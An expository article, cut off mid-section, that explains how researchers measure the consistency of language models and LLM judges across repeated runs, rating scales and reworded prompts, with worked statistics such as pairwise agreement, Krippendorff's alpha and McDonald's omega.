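# Self-consistency and inter-scale consistency as measures of language model reliability

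## What consistency measures test, and what reliability means

A language model is a program that answers a prompt by continuing the text. Consistency measures record how closely a model's answers agree when it is given the same item more than once. An item is what the model is asked to answer or rate, such as a question or an essay, and a run is one sampled answer to a prompt. Researchers apply these measures to chatbots, to agents that carry out tasks with software tools, and to judges, which are language models that rate or compare texts.

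These measures are attractive mainly because they need no answer key. People disagree about what a good score is worth, and the disagreement is partly about the word "reliability", which has a narrow meaning in the science of measurement and a much wider one in ordinary speech.

### Why one prompt gets different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software samples one, meaning that it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model judging a text assigns probability 0.6 to the token "4" and 0.4 to the token "3" when it gives its mark. Over ten runs, about four of the marks will be 3, even though the text and the prompt are the same each time.

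A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At *T* = 1, the judge's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 stay the same. At *T* = 0.5 they become 0.69 and 0.31, and at *T* = 2 they become 0.55 and 0.45. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches one, until the judge writes 4 every time.

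In longer answers the draws compound, because each token becomes part of the text that the model continues. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that two runs can therefore end in contradictory answers even when the context is the same. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from PaLM-540B, a Google model of that time, which was asked whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States. When the software always chose the most likely token, the answer began by restating the claim as a fact and ended in "yes". Two sampled runs, one beginning with Albany, New York, and the other with population figures, ended in "no".

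A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round, so the order of additions affects the sum: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, the batch size changes the order in which the server adds numbers, and that size depends on how busy the server is. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, the lab got 80 different completions out of 1,000 runs at temperature zero from a large open-weight model. With software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, it got 1,000 identical ones. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference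 in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same remedy in SGLang, a program for running models, so people who run their own models can get exactly repeatable outputs.

Customers of the large commercial models often cannot set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for developers, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any temperature other than the default, and a setting of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 has no temperature setting, so the experimenters ran it three times on the same 43 software requirements. The success rate stayed close to 96% in every run, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements, which shows that an average can stay stable while individual answers vary.

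Temperature zero, where it is available, also has a drawback. The judge with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 would give a 4 in every run, so its marks alone would make a near coin-flip look like a settled opinion. *GYROval* relays a statistical version of this warning from Miller. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across them. If we average many samples per question, the variance of the question scores is 1/12. At temperature zero, every probability becomes 0 or 1, and the variance rises to 1/4. Temperature zero removes the variation between runs but increases the variation between questions, which repeating the runs cannot reduce.

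### Agreement in place of an answer key

Measuring how often a model is right requires the right answers, which are easy to get for school arithmetic. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, give a harder example, in which a language model evaluates another model's tumour diagnoses and expert physicians disagree about the answer. Experts can also disagree about what mark an essay deserves. Panels of human raters can substitute for an answer key, but they are expensive.

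Checking for agreement offers a way around this. If a question has one right answer and a model gives two different ones, we can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing which. Matching answers do not show that the model is right, however, because it may have made the same mistake twice.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty also show that a single run can hide how much results vary. They used three language models as judges to pick the best of five answers to questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They repeated this 100 times at a temperature of 0.25, changing only the random seed. Agreement among the judges ranged from 0.167 to 1.000 across repetitions, with a median of 0.433. A researcher who ran the comparison once could have published any of these figures. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures describe older models, but the argument for repeating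 a measurement does not depend on them.

Measuring consistency also requires deciding when two answers are the same. In a multiple-choice test each answer is a single letter, and *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) calls the comparison trivial. Free-text answers have to be compared by meaning. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) define consistency as the degree to which a model gives responses with equivalent meaning when it receives the same prompt repeatedly, and they use human readers to judge equivalence.

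### Repeatable, invariant, accurate, valid

A judge that marks essays can be good or bad in at least four separate ways, and confusing them leads to faulty arguments about consistency.

Repeatability, the simplest of these, means that the same prompt gets the same answer again, whether or not the answer is good. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on whether five attempts at a task all have the same outcome, success or failure. An agent that fails all five times gets the same full score on this measure as one that succeeds all five times.

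Invariance means that the answer stays the same when the input changes in ways that should not matter. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". A judge can be perfectly repeatable but not invariant, for example if it always scores an essay 4 when asked how convincing it is and 2 when asked how persuasive it is. Unlike repeatability, invariance requires someone to decide first that the change should not matter, and it is debatable whether "convincing" and "persuasive" are close enough in meaning.

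Accuracy is agreement with the right answer, so computing it requires an answer key. Wu and colleagues argue that consistency may help predict accuracy but is a separate property.

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure. *GYROval* notes that reproducible outputs do not guarantee it. For example, a judge that in effect marks essays by their length will give the same marks when it is run again or when the prompt is reworded, but those marks still measure length. They may even match the key, if the better essays in the test set happen to be longer. A key can also lack validity. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, and left out 24 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong reference answers. A model could lose accuracy on those tasks by doing the job properly.

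### Two uses of the word "reliable"

In psychometrics, the measurement of people by tests and questionnaires, "reliability" means something close to repeatability. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty apply this meaning to language models. In their example, a reliable weather forecaster gives similar predictions for the same day, even if the predictions are often wrong. Their statistic, McDonald's omega, estimates how much of the variation in a set of judgments reflects one underlying judgment and how much is random error. This underlying or "true" judgment is the one the judge tends towards over many repetitions, and it need not be correct.

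Outside psychometrics, a reliable person or machine deserves trust, which depends largely on being right. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people in which the most common worry about AI was unreliability, a category that covered hallucinations, inaccuracies and the work of checking for them. Psychometricians would call a model reliable if it repeated the same falsehood in every run, even though such falsehoods are what those respondents worried about.

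Engineers use "reliability" in another way. Drawing on aviation and nuclear power, Rabanser and colleagues define it as repeatable behaviour, stability when conditions change, confidence that matches performance, and limited damage when something fails. They deliberately exclude accuracy. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, they found that reliability in this sense had improved only a little, while accuracy had risen a good deal. Someone who calls a model reliable when it is usually right could just as reasonably conclude from the same runs that reliability had improved steadily for two years.

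Research papers also disagree on what "reliability" means. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty list papers that equate it with agreement with humans, papers that equate it with accuracy, and papers that never define it. A claim that a model is "reliable" therefore means little unless the reader knows what was measured.

### Three comparisons

Consistency studies differ in what they hold fixed between one answer and the next.

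The simplest design repeats the identical prompt. Agreement among the answers is self-consistency, and any disagreement comes from sampling or from the rounding effects described above. Another design changes the wording of the question while keeping its meaning, which gives rephrasing consistency. A further one keeps the item and changes the rating scale: a text that gets 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 should get something near 8 on a scale from 1 to 10. Agreement of this kind is inter-scale consistency. (The "scale" is the rating scale. The size of the model has nothing to do with it.)

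Repeating the identical prompt tests repeatability, and the other two designs test invariance. The two properties are not independent, because a model that varies on a fixed prompt will also seem to vary when the wording changes. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports results for both exact repeats and altered prompts on two small models from 2024. At temperature zero, exact repeats gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with gpt-4o-mini and 9% with llama3.1-8b. With altered prompts, the shares rose to 57% and 27%. These figures count outputs as distinct if even one word differs, whether or not the meaning changes. Someone who had run only the altered prompts would have attributed all of the 57% to the wording, although a good part of that variation occurs even when the wording is fixed. A study of rephrasing or of rating scales therefore needs exact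 repeats for comparison.

### A method with the same name

"Self-consistency" is also the published name of something else. Wang and colleagues gave it to a decoding method, that is, a procedure for getting an answer out of a model. The user prompts the model to write out its reasoning before the answer, samples several such runs (40 in the main experiments), ignores the reasoning and keeps the final answer that occurs most often:

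$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here *m* is the number of runs, *aᵢ* is the final answer of run *i*, and the indicator 𝟙 is 1 if run *i* ended in *a* and 0 otherwise. If five runs on an arithmetic problem end in 25, 40, 25, 25 and 15, the method returns 25. It worked well on the models of 2022, raising PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes the procedure under the heading "Self-Consistency (Majority Voting)", though "majority voting over samples" is a clearer term.

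The vote returns an answer, while the measure scores how far the five answers agree. That score would be the same if every 25 were a 26. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a model that is right in only 30% of runs but whose wrong answers scatter over many values. The right answer still wins the vote, so the output is accurate even though self-consistency is poor.

The two are connected in one way. Wang and colleagues also recorded the share of runs that agreed with the winning answer, three out of five in the example, and called it "consistency". On GSM8K, this share was higher where the model was more accurate, and they proposed it as a sign of how far to trust an answer.

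### Four judges

An invented example shows how these notions differ. Four texts have true merits of 1, 2, 4 and 5. Each of four judges rates every text twice on a scale from 1 to 5, using the same prompt both times.

| Text | True merit | Careful judge | Noisy judge | Constant judge | Extreme judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| B | 2 | 2, 3 | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
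| C | 4 | 4, 4 | 2, 3 | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| D | 5 | 5, 4 | 4, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

The column of true merit exists only because the example is made up. Anyone who rates real texts without an answer key has to use the other columns to decide which of these judges is reliable.

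## Agreement when the same prompt is repeated

If the column of true merit is hidden, the easiest thing to check is whether each of the four judges gives a text the same mark twice. The constant and extreme judges do so for all four texts, the careful judge for two and the noisy judge for none. This count is crude because it treats the careful judge's change from 2 to 3 the same as a jump from 1 to 5, and it doesn't correct for matches that happen by chance. Researchers can use several other scores, but these can give very different numbers for the same runs.

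### Five scores for the same runs

When a model answers the same prompt several times, the simplest measure of agreement is the modal share, the fraction of runs that gave the most frequent answer. The flip rate is one minus the modal share. Pairwise agreement is the fraction of pairs of runs that gave the same answer. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. It is 0 bits when all runs agree and highest when every possible answer is equally common.

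$$\text{modal share}=\frac{\max_a n_a}{K}\qquad \text{pairwise agreement}=\frac{\sum_a n_a(n_a-1)}{K(K-1)}\qquad H=-\sum_a \frac{n_a}{K}\log_2\frac{n_a}{K}$$

The fifth score, the all-runs-identical rate, is the share of items that get the same result on every run. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) uses it, under the name "exact consistency", for judges that mark each text three times from 0 to 100. On a scale this fine, a text marked 71, 71 and 72 counts as inconsistent.

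The five runs from the previous section ended in 25, 40, 25, 25 and 15, so the modal share is 0.6 and the flip rate is 0.4. Three of the ten pairs match, so pairwise agreement is 0.3, and the entropy is 1.37 bits. If the last run had ended in 40 instead of 15, the modal share would still be 0.6, but pairwise agreement would rise to 0.4 and entropy would fall to 0.97 bits, because the two minority answers would match.

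If the model gives answer *a* with probability *pₐ*, two runs match with probability Σ*pₐ*², and *K* runs all match with probability Σ*pₐ*ᴷ. For an item with two possible answers, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the modal share over many runs is 0.90. Pairwise agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and the chance that five runs all match is 0.59. Three papers using these different measures could correctly report 90%, 82% and 59% for the same model.

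This happens with real data too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) describes a judge used to help pick the best of eight successive attempts by a table-reading program at each of 39 tables. The judge scored all 312 attempts three times. All three scores matched in 68.6% of cases, and any two runs matched in 76% to 81%. Together these figures imply that exactly two scores agreed in each of the other 98 cases. But the set of top-scoring attempts was the same in all three runs for only 16 tables, so both measures of agreement overstate how consistently the judge identified the best attempts.

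*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) nearly contradicts itself for the same reason. The researchers put each query five times to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, two models from 2024, at a temperature of 0.2. When the task was to predict the emoji that belongs to a tweet, more than half of the queries got inconsistent answers. Yet the paper also places both models in a zone of high consistency on that task, because there it measures consistency by modal share. By that measure, a query with four matching answers out of five still scores 0.8.

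### What the number of runs does

Some of these scores depend on how many times the experimenter repeats the prompt. The table gives the expected value for an item with two possible answers.

| Answer probabilities | Score | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | Modal share | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | Pairwise agreement | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| | All runs identical | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
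| 0.5 and 0.5 | Modal share | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| | Pairwise agreement | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | All runs identical | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

The modal share overstates consistency when there are few runs. With three runs and two possible answers, it can't fall below two thirds, so even a model that answered by coin toss would average 0.75. The all-runs-identical rate tends to fall as runs are added, because each extra run is another chance for a mismatch, so a rate from three runs can't be compared with a rate from ten. Pairwise agreement has the same average however many runs there are, and more runs only make it more precise.

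### Correcting for lucky matches

Answers also match by chance, and more often when a model strongly favours one answer. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of a task with two labels, one of which comes up 95% of the time. Two sets of labels drawn at random in those proportions would match on average on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly below chance.

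Their preferred remedy is Krippendorff's alpha, which Klaus Krippendorff developed for content analysis, where several people sort the same material into categories:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement *Dₒ* is the average distance between two ratings of the same item. The expected disagreement *Dₑ* is the average distance between two ratings drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. Alpha is 1 when repeats always match. It is 0 when two ratings of the same item differ as much, on average, as two ratings drawn from the pool, and negative when they differ more.

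For numerical marks, the usual distance is the squared difference. The careful judge's pairs of marks were (1, 1), (2, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 4), with squared differences of 0, 1, 0 and 1, so *Dₒ* = 0.5. Its eight marks form 28 possible pairs, whose squared differences add up to 128, so *Dₑ* = 128/28 = 4.57. Alpha is 1 − 0.5/4.57 = 0.89. The noisy judge's pairs differ by 3, 3, 1 and 3, so *Dₒ* = 28/4 = 7. Its *Dₑ* is 124/28 = 4.43, about the same as the careful judge's, and its alpha is 1 − 7/4.43 = −0.58. Alpha is negative because the noisy judge's two marks for the same text differ more, on average, than its marks for different texts.

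Alpha depends heavily on the choice of distance. If we treat the marks as labels, so that any mismatch counts as 1, the careful judge's alpha drops from 0.89 to 0.42. An ordinal distance, which uses only the order of the marks and how often each occurs, is a common compromise for scales from 1 to 5. Versions of the formula also differ slightly. The one Haldar and Hockenmaier print lets a rating be paired with itself, which lowers the careful judge's *Dₑ* to 4.00 and its alpha to 0.875. The two versions agree when there are thousands of ratings.

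Alpha corrects only for chance agreement. The extreme judge gets a perfect 1. For the constant judge, observed and expected disagreement are both zero, so alpha is undefined.

### Alpha for three open models

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight judge models from 2024 and 2025 three times each at a temperature of 0.6. The one labelled DeepSeek-R1 in the results is a smaller Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, so its figures do not describe R1 itself. On SummaC, a collection of news summaries, the judges decided whether each summary agreed with its source article. On MT-Bench, they compared two chatbots' conversations and picked the better one or declared a tie.

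| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | SummaC accuracy, one run | Majority of three runs | Without sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.265 | 59.1% ± 2.1 | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.507 | 69.8% ± 0.5 | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.563 | 79.4% ± 0.3 | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Each accuracy is the average of the hit rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries, and the ± is the standard deviation between runs. None of the alphas reaches 0.8, the usual threshold for good agreement. On MT-Bench, even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Adding more runs, up to ten in early trials, did not change alpha significantly, as expected for a measure calculated from pairs.

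For comparison with 0.507, the human raters on MT-Bench reached an alpha of 0.478 with one another, so two of the judges agreed with themselves slightly more than people agreed with each other. This comparison favors the judges, because a rater should agree more with himself than with someone else. Nobody had asked the humans to rate the same conversation twice, which Haldar and Hockenmaier name as a gap in the field's data. Without those repeat ratings, 0.8 is a threshold borrowed from other tasks, and perhaps no rater could reach it on this one.

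The third benchmark, SummEval, has 1,700 summaries, which the judges rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The DeepSeek and Qwen judges' ratings agreed well across repeats on coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges had very low alphas on fluency. Haldar and Hockenmaier suspect that the task may be poorly defined. The formula for alpha could also explain the low values. If a judge gives nearly every summary the same high mark for fluency, *Dₑ* is tiny, and a few stray marks are enough to make alpha very low even though most repeats match.

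### Verdicts that flip

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) used far more runs on far fewer items. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 and GPT-4.1-mini from 2025, compared two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at a temperature of 1. The mean flip rates were 13.3% and 13.9%.

Hardly any questions had a flip rate close to the mean of 14%, and the medians were only 4% and 6%. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten, but each judge also had eight questions with flip rates above 20%. Verdicts flipped mostly on coding, writing and reasoning questions, and rarely on knowledge questions.

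One question had a flip rate of 56%. The rate can exceed half because the judges could also declare a tie, and with three possible verdicts it can go as high as two thirds. At 56%, the most common verdict came up in 22 of the 50 runs and the other two shared the remaining 28, so each of those two came up at least six times. Yagubyan calls this "worse than a fair 50/50 split", but that comparison assumes only two possible verdicts.

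The flip rate is the chance that a run departs from the majority verdict, but he also treats it as the chance that a re-run would change the result, about one in seven. The chance that two runs differ is higher, because either one may depart from the majority. For an item with two outcomes and a flip rate of 0.14, it is 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.24, or nearly one in four. The roughly 14 outcomes he counts as "incorrect" in a benchmark of 100 questions are only verdicts that differ from the judge's own majority.

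Two features of the design pushed the flip rates up. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of answers close in quality, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when scored separately, so the results are best read as a stress test on near-ties. He also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so the prompts were not strictly identical, and a judge biased towards the first answer would flip even with no randomness in its output.

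Agreement rates are still useful for deciding how many times to run a prompt. A single run matched the majority of all 50 in 86.6% of cases. Three runs raised this to about 90%, and eleven to 95%. For the 15 questions with flip rates of at least 10%, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and 50 runs were not enough for 95%. When a judge has almost no preference between the options, more runs mainly confirm this.

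### Multiple-choice answers

In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (2026), the conference version of *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues asked 26 open models each question ten times. They counted a question as consistently answered if at least nine of the ten answers were the same. They reasoned that a model can pass this test practically every time only if it gives its most likely answer with a probability of about 0.99. But a question with a probability of 0.9 would still pass 74% of the time, so the rule is more lenient than the name "0.99-consistency" suggests.

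Even so, small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), typically passed on only 50% to 85% of questions. Some results fell outside that range. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, the share at the lowest temperature ran from 20% for the first Llama model to 96% for a model with extra medical training. Three models of about 50 to 80 billion parameters, tested only on general-knowledge questions, reached 96% to 99% at their best temperature. Pinhanez and colleagues caution that larger models may have seen more of the test questions during training, and memorised answers are easy to repeat.

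Temperature had a large effect on the consistency of small models. Llama-3-8B answered 53% of the general-knowledge questions consistently at a temperature of 0.3, 25% at 0.7 and 11% at 1.0. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 answered 98%, 96% and 94% consistently at the same temperatures. A small model's consistency score therefore means little unless the temperature is reported with it.

The benchmark total did not show this inconsistency. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama-3-8B failed the consistency test on nearly half of the questions, but its accuracy varied between the ten repetitions with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. Over thousands of questions, answers that change from right to wrong roughly cancel those that change from wrong to right.

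### Temperature zero

Lowering the temperature raises agreement between repeated runs, but it hides the judge's uncertainty rather than reducing it. For the judge that gives a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4, pairwise agreement is 0.52 at a temperature of 1, 0.57 at 0.5, 0.97 at 0.1 and 1 at zero.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call this "fixed randomness". Their three judges, all from 2024, got a perfect reliability score at temperature zero on every benchmark, so those scores could not show which judge was most consistent. At four temperatures from 0.25 to 1, they scored between 0.42 and 0.80.

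Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that fixing the output by switching off sampling lowers accuracy. The last column of their table is below the single-run average for all three judges, but only by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points, which is no more than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. The better argument against switching off sampling is that it gives up the majority vote, which raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 2.5 points over a single run.

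Hosted models are not fully repeatable even at temperature zero, because of the rounding and batching effects described earlier. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores on 94% of items when it judged the same answers three times at temperature zero. At temperature zero, Yagubyan's flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though one question still had a rate of 50%. He attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers but did not test this. If he kept shuffling the order of the answers, a deterministic judge that always preferred the first answer would also show a flip rate of about 50%.

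Rounding changes the output only when the top tokens are nearly tied, so the items that still vary at temperature zero are probably ones where the model gives competing answers similar probabilities. Sampling at an ordinary temperature finds these items more reliably, as does reading the token probabilities where the provider reveals them.

### Coefficients for pooled runs

Some reliability coefficients answer a different question from all of the above. The score that Schroeder and Wood-Doughty used, McDonald's omega, estimates how reliable the *sum* of all the runs is:

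$$\omega=\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2+\sum_i\theta_{ii}+2\sum_{i<j}\theta_{ij}}$$

Here λᵢ is how strongly run *i* is linked to the judge's underlying judgment, θᵢᵢ is the random error in that run, and θᵢⱼ is any error that two runs share. The method assumes that one underlying judgment exists, that error does not depend on it, and that the runs' errors are unrelated, so θᵢⱼ is zero.

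If all runs are also equally good, the formula reduces to one that needs only the correlation *r* between two single runs:

$$\omega_K=\frac{K\,r}{1+(K-1)\,r}$$

This coefficient grows with *K* because random errors average out in a sum. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) shows the same effect for a related coefficient, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. The intraclass correlation was 0.748 for a single grading and 0.937 for the average of five, which is also what the formula gives for *r* = 0.748 and *K* = 5.

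Schroeder and Wood-Doughty pooled 100 runs. Under the simplified formula, an omega of 0.70 for 100 runs corresponds to a correlation of 0.02 between single runs, which is almost no agreement. The formula assumes that all runs are equally good, which real runs are not, so 0.02 is not an estimate for their judges. But it shows that a reader who takes omega for run-to-run agreement could badly overestimate that agreement. Omega is also made for numerical scores, and these judges chose among five answers lettered A to E in random order.

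Sunkavalli (2026) avoids the confusion in *LLM Judges as Raters* by stating how many runs each figure refers to. Twelve judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, marked school essays at least three times each at a temperature of 0.7. The coefficient, which the paper calls dependability, reached 0.80 with at most two runs. By the formula above, the coefficient for a single run is therefore at least 0.67. Most of the remaining variation came from the temperature setting.

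### Models of 2026

Recent judges are more consistent than those in *Rating Roulette* when the task leaves little room for opinion. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, had judges check whether the technical standard cited in an answer was still in force. When they reran a set of prompts from a pilot, 7 of 1,152 scores changed for GPT-5.5, 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are not flip rates, because only some of the 1,152 scores came from repeated prompts and the format of the requests had changed since the pilot.

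*ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, tested how consistently one open-weight judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, scores the same answers. Over five runs at a temperature of 0.7, the judge gave the same score every time to between 86% and 90% of the 9,045 answers from each model. The models' overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied by at most 0.0017, which is steady enough to rank models.

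*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports average similarities between 0.93 and 0.97, on a scale from 0 to 1, for free-text answers to prompts about bird flu, with each prompt run 30 times. These scores measure closeness in meaning, so they cannot be compared with a rate of exact matches.

Models differ more in consistency on harder tasks. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) includes 25 solvable problems that each model attempted three times. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 in every run. GPT-6 Sol solved 16 in every run and another eight in only one or two runs. The two models' first-run scores were close enough that their margins of error overlapped.

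The same study had a problem that no formula for agreement can fix. About a day after the first runs, the experimenters repeated part of the work with the same prompt and the same reported model name, and Claude Opus 5's score fell by more than its three earlier runs had varied. They could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model behind the name or whether three runs had understated its normal variation. Sunkavalli guarded against this problem by having every judge mark a fixed set of 12 essays at the start, middle and end of the study. This precaution was unexpectedly useful when the provider withdrew one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4, partway through.

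## Agreement when the question is rephrased

People who want the same fact rarely ask for it in the same words, so a model that always gives the same answer to one prompt may still give two users different answers. Studies of rephrasing consistency test for this, but a different answer counts against the model only if both wordings ask the same thing.

### Every pair of wordings

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure of consistency across rephrased prompts in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, and later studies adapted it. They tested BERT and its relatives, models from around 2019 that fill in a missing word. For example, a consistent model gives the same network for "Seinfeld originally aired on ___" and "Seinfeld premiered on ___". Their dataset, ParaRel, contains 328 such sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as the one between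 a country and its capital.

If a model gives the answers *a₁* to *aₙ* to *n* wordings of one factual query, its consistency on that fact is the share of pairs that match:

$$C=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{k<l}\mathbb{1}(a_k=a_l)$$

This is again pairwise agreement, but across wordings instead of runs. The score for a relation is the average of *C* over its facts. Elazar and colleagues took the model's top answer each time, so sampling does not affect the score.

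BERT-large gave answers to three wordings of each of the following questions. For the maker of the Nissan Livina Geniss, it gave Nissan once and Renault twice, so one pair in three matches and *C* is 0.33. For the developer of iCloud, it gave Microsoft, Google and Sony, so *C* is 0. For the capital of Wales, it gave Cardiff all three times, so *C* is 1. *C* is also 1 for the company behind Yahoo! Messenger, where the model gave the same wrong answer, Microsoft, all three times.

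BERT-large had the highest average consistency, at 61.1%, ranging from 92% for capitals to 44% for owners. It answered 48.1% of queries correctly in their standard wording, but only 29.5% in every wording. Answers matched only 78.7% of the time even between patterns that shared the same vocabulary and the same grammatical link between subject and answer but differed in things like tense.

Two restrictions make these numbers easier to interpret. Elazar and colleagues left out relations with several right answers, because a model that names Greece as a neighbour of Albania when asked one way and Kosovo when asked another has not contradicted itself. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), which uses an improved version of ParaRel, keeps this restriction. Elazar and colleagues also made the model choose from a list of possible answers for each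 relation. This makes the task easier, as they point out, and lets them check whether two answers match with a simple test of equality.

### Answers in free text

That test fails for chatbots, because "Cardiff" and "It's Cardiff, on the south coast" are different strings. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, therefore replaced equality with a function *f* that scores from 0 to 1 how far two answers *yᵢ* and *yⱼ* have the same meaning:

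$$C_{\text{sem}}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} f(y_i,y_j)$$

The sum includes each pair in both orders because *f* can depend on the order. For example, "she lives in Paris" implies "she lives in France", but the reverse does not hold.

They tried several versions of *f* on answers to reworded questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A 2022 version of GPT-3 answered 100 of the questions, and the much smaller OPT models were also tested. Three volunteers judged whether pairs of answers from one OPT model meant the same thing, and the last column gives each version's correlation with their judgments.

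| How *f* compares two answers | GPT-3 | Smallest OPT model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer implies the other | 42.5 | 26.1 | 0.70 |
| A paraphrase detector accepts the pair | 62.2 | 27.7 | 0.52 |
| BERTScore, a measure of similar meaning | 92.3 | 90.7 | 0.54 |
| Shared words | 30.4 | 12.0 | 0.32 |
| Shared names | 19.8 | 12.2 | 0.15 |

Every row scores the same GPT-3 answers, but their measured consistency ranges from 20% to 92% depending on the metric. BERTScore gives GPT-3 nearly the same score as a model with less than a thousandth of its parameters. Raj and colleagues explain that BERTScore measures similarity, and that similar answers can still conflict. For example, "The mushroom is safe to eat" and "The mushroom is not safe to eat" contradict each other but differ by only one word.

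They also warn that any error in *f* becomes an error in the score. Suppose *f* accepts 90% of the pairs that really match and 20% of the pairs that don't. If a model's answers truly match in a share *C* of pairs, it scores 0.9*C* + 0.2(1 − *C*), or 0.2 + 0.7*C*. A model with *C* = 0.9 gets 0.83, and one with *C* = 0.1 gets 0.27. The ranking is still correct, but the gap shrinks from 0.80 to 0.56. If *f* makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, perhaps because those answers are longer, the ranking can also be wrong.

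A language model can also serve as *f*. Sotic and Kamps (2025) used one in *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, where they varied the tone and structure of prompts. The score then also reflects the judge's variation between runs. Sampling from the model under test similarly adds variation that can be mistaken for an effect of wording. When Raj and colleagues sampled the answers instead of taking the most likely tokens, the paraphrase detector's score for the largest OPT model fell from 37.6 to 14.2.

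### Both right or both wrong

If a model answers nearly everything correctly, its answers to different wordings must agree most of the time. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) gives a way to calculate how much they must agree. The study used reasoning problems with two possible answers. In one, a woman throws a bowling ball down an alley, and the model must decide whether the ball falling in the gutter makes it more or less likely that she is getting a strike. People wrote 7,782 paraphrases for 1,000 such problems, and one of the researchers checked every paraphrase.

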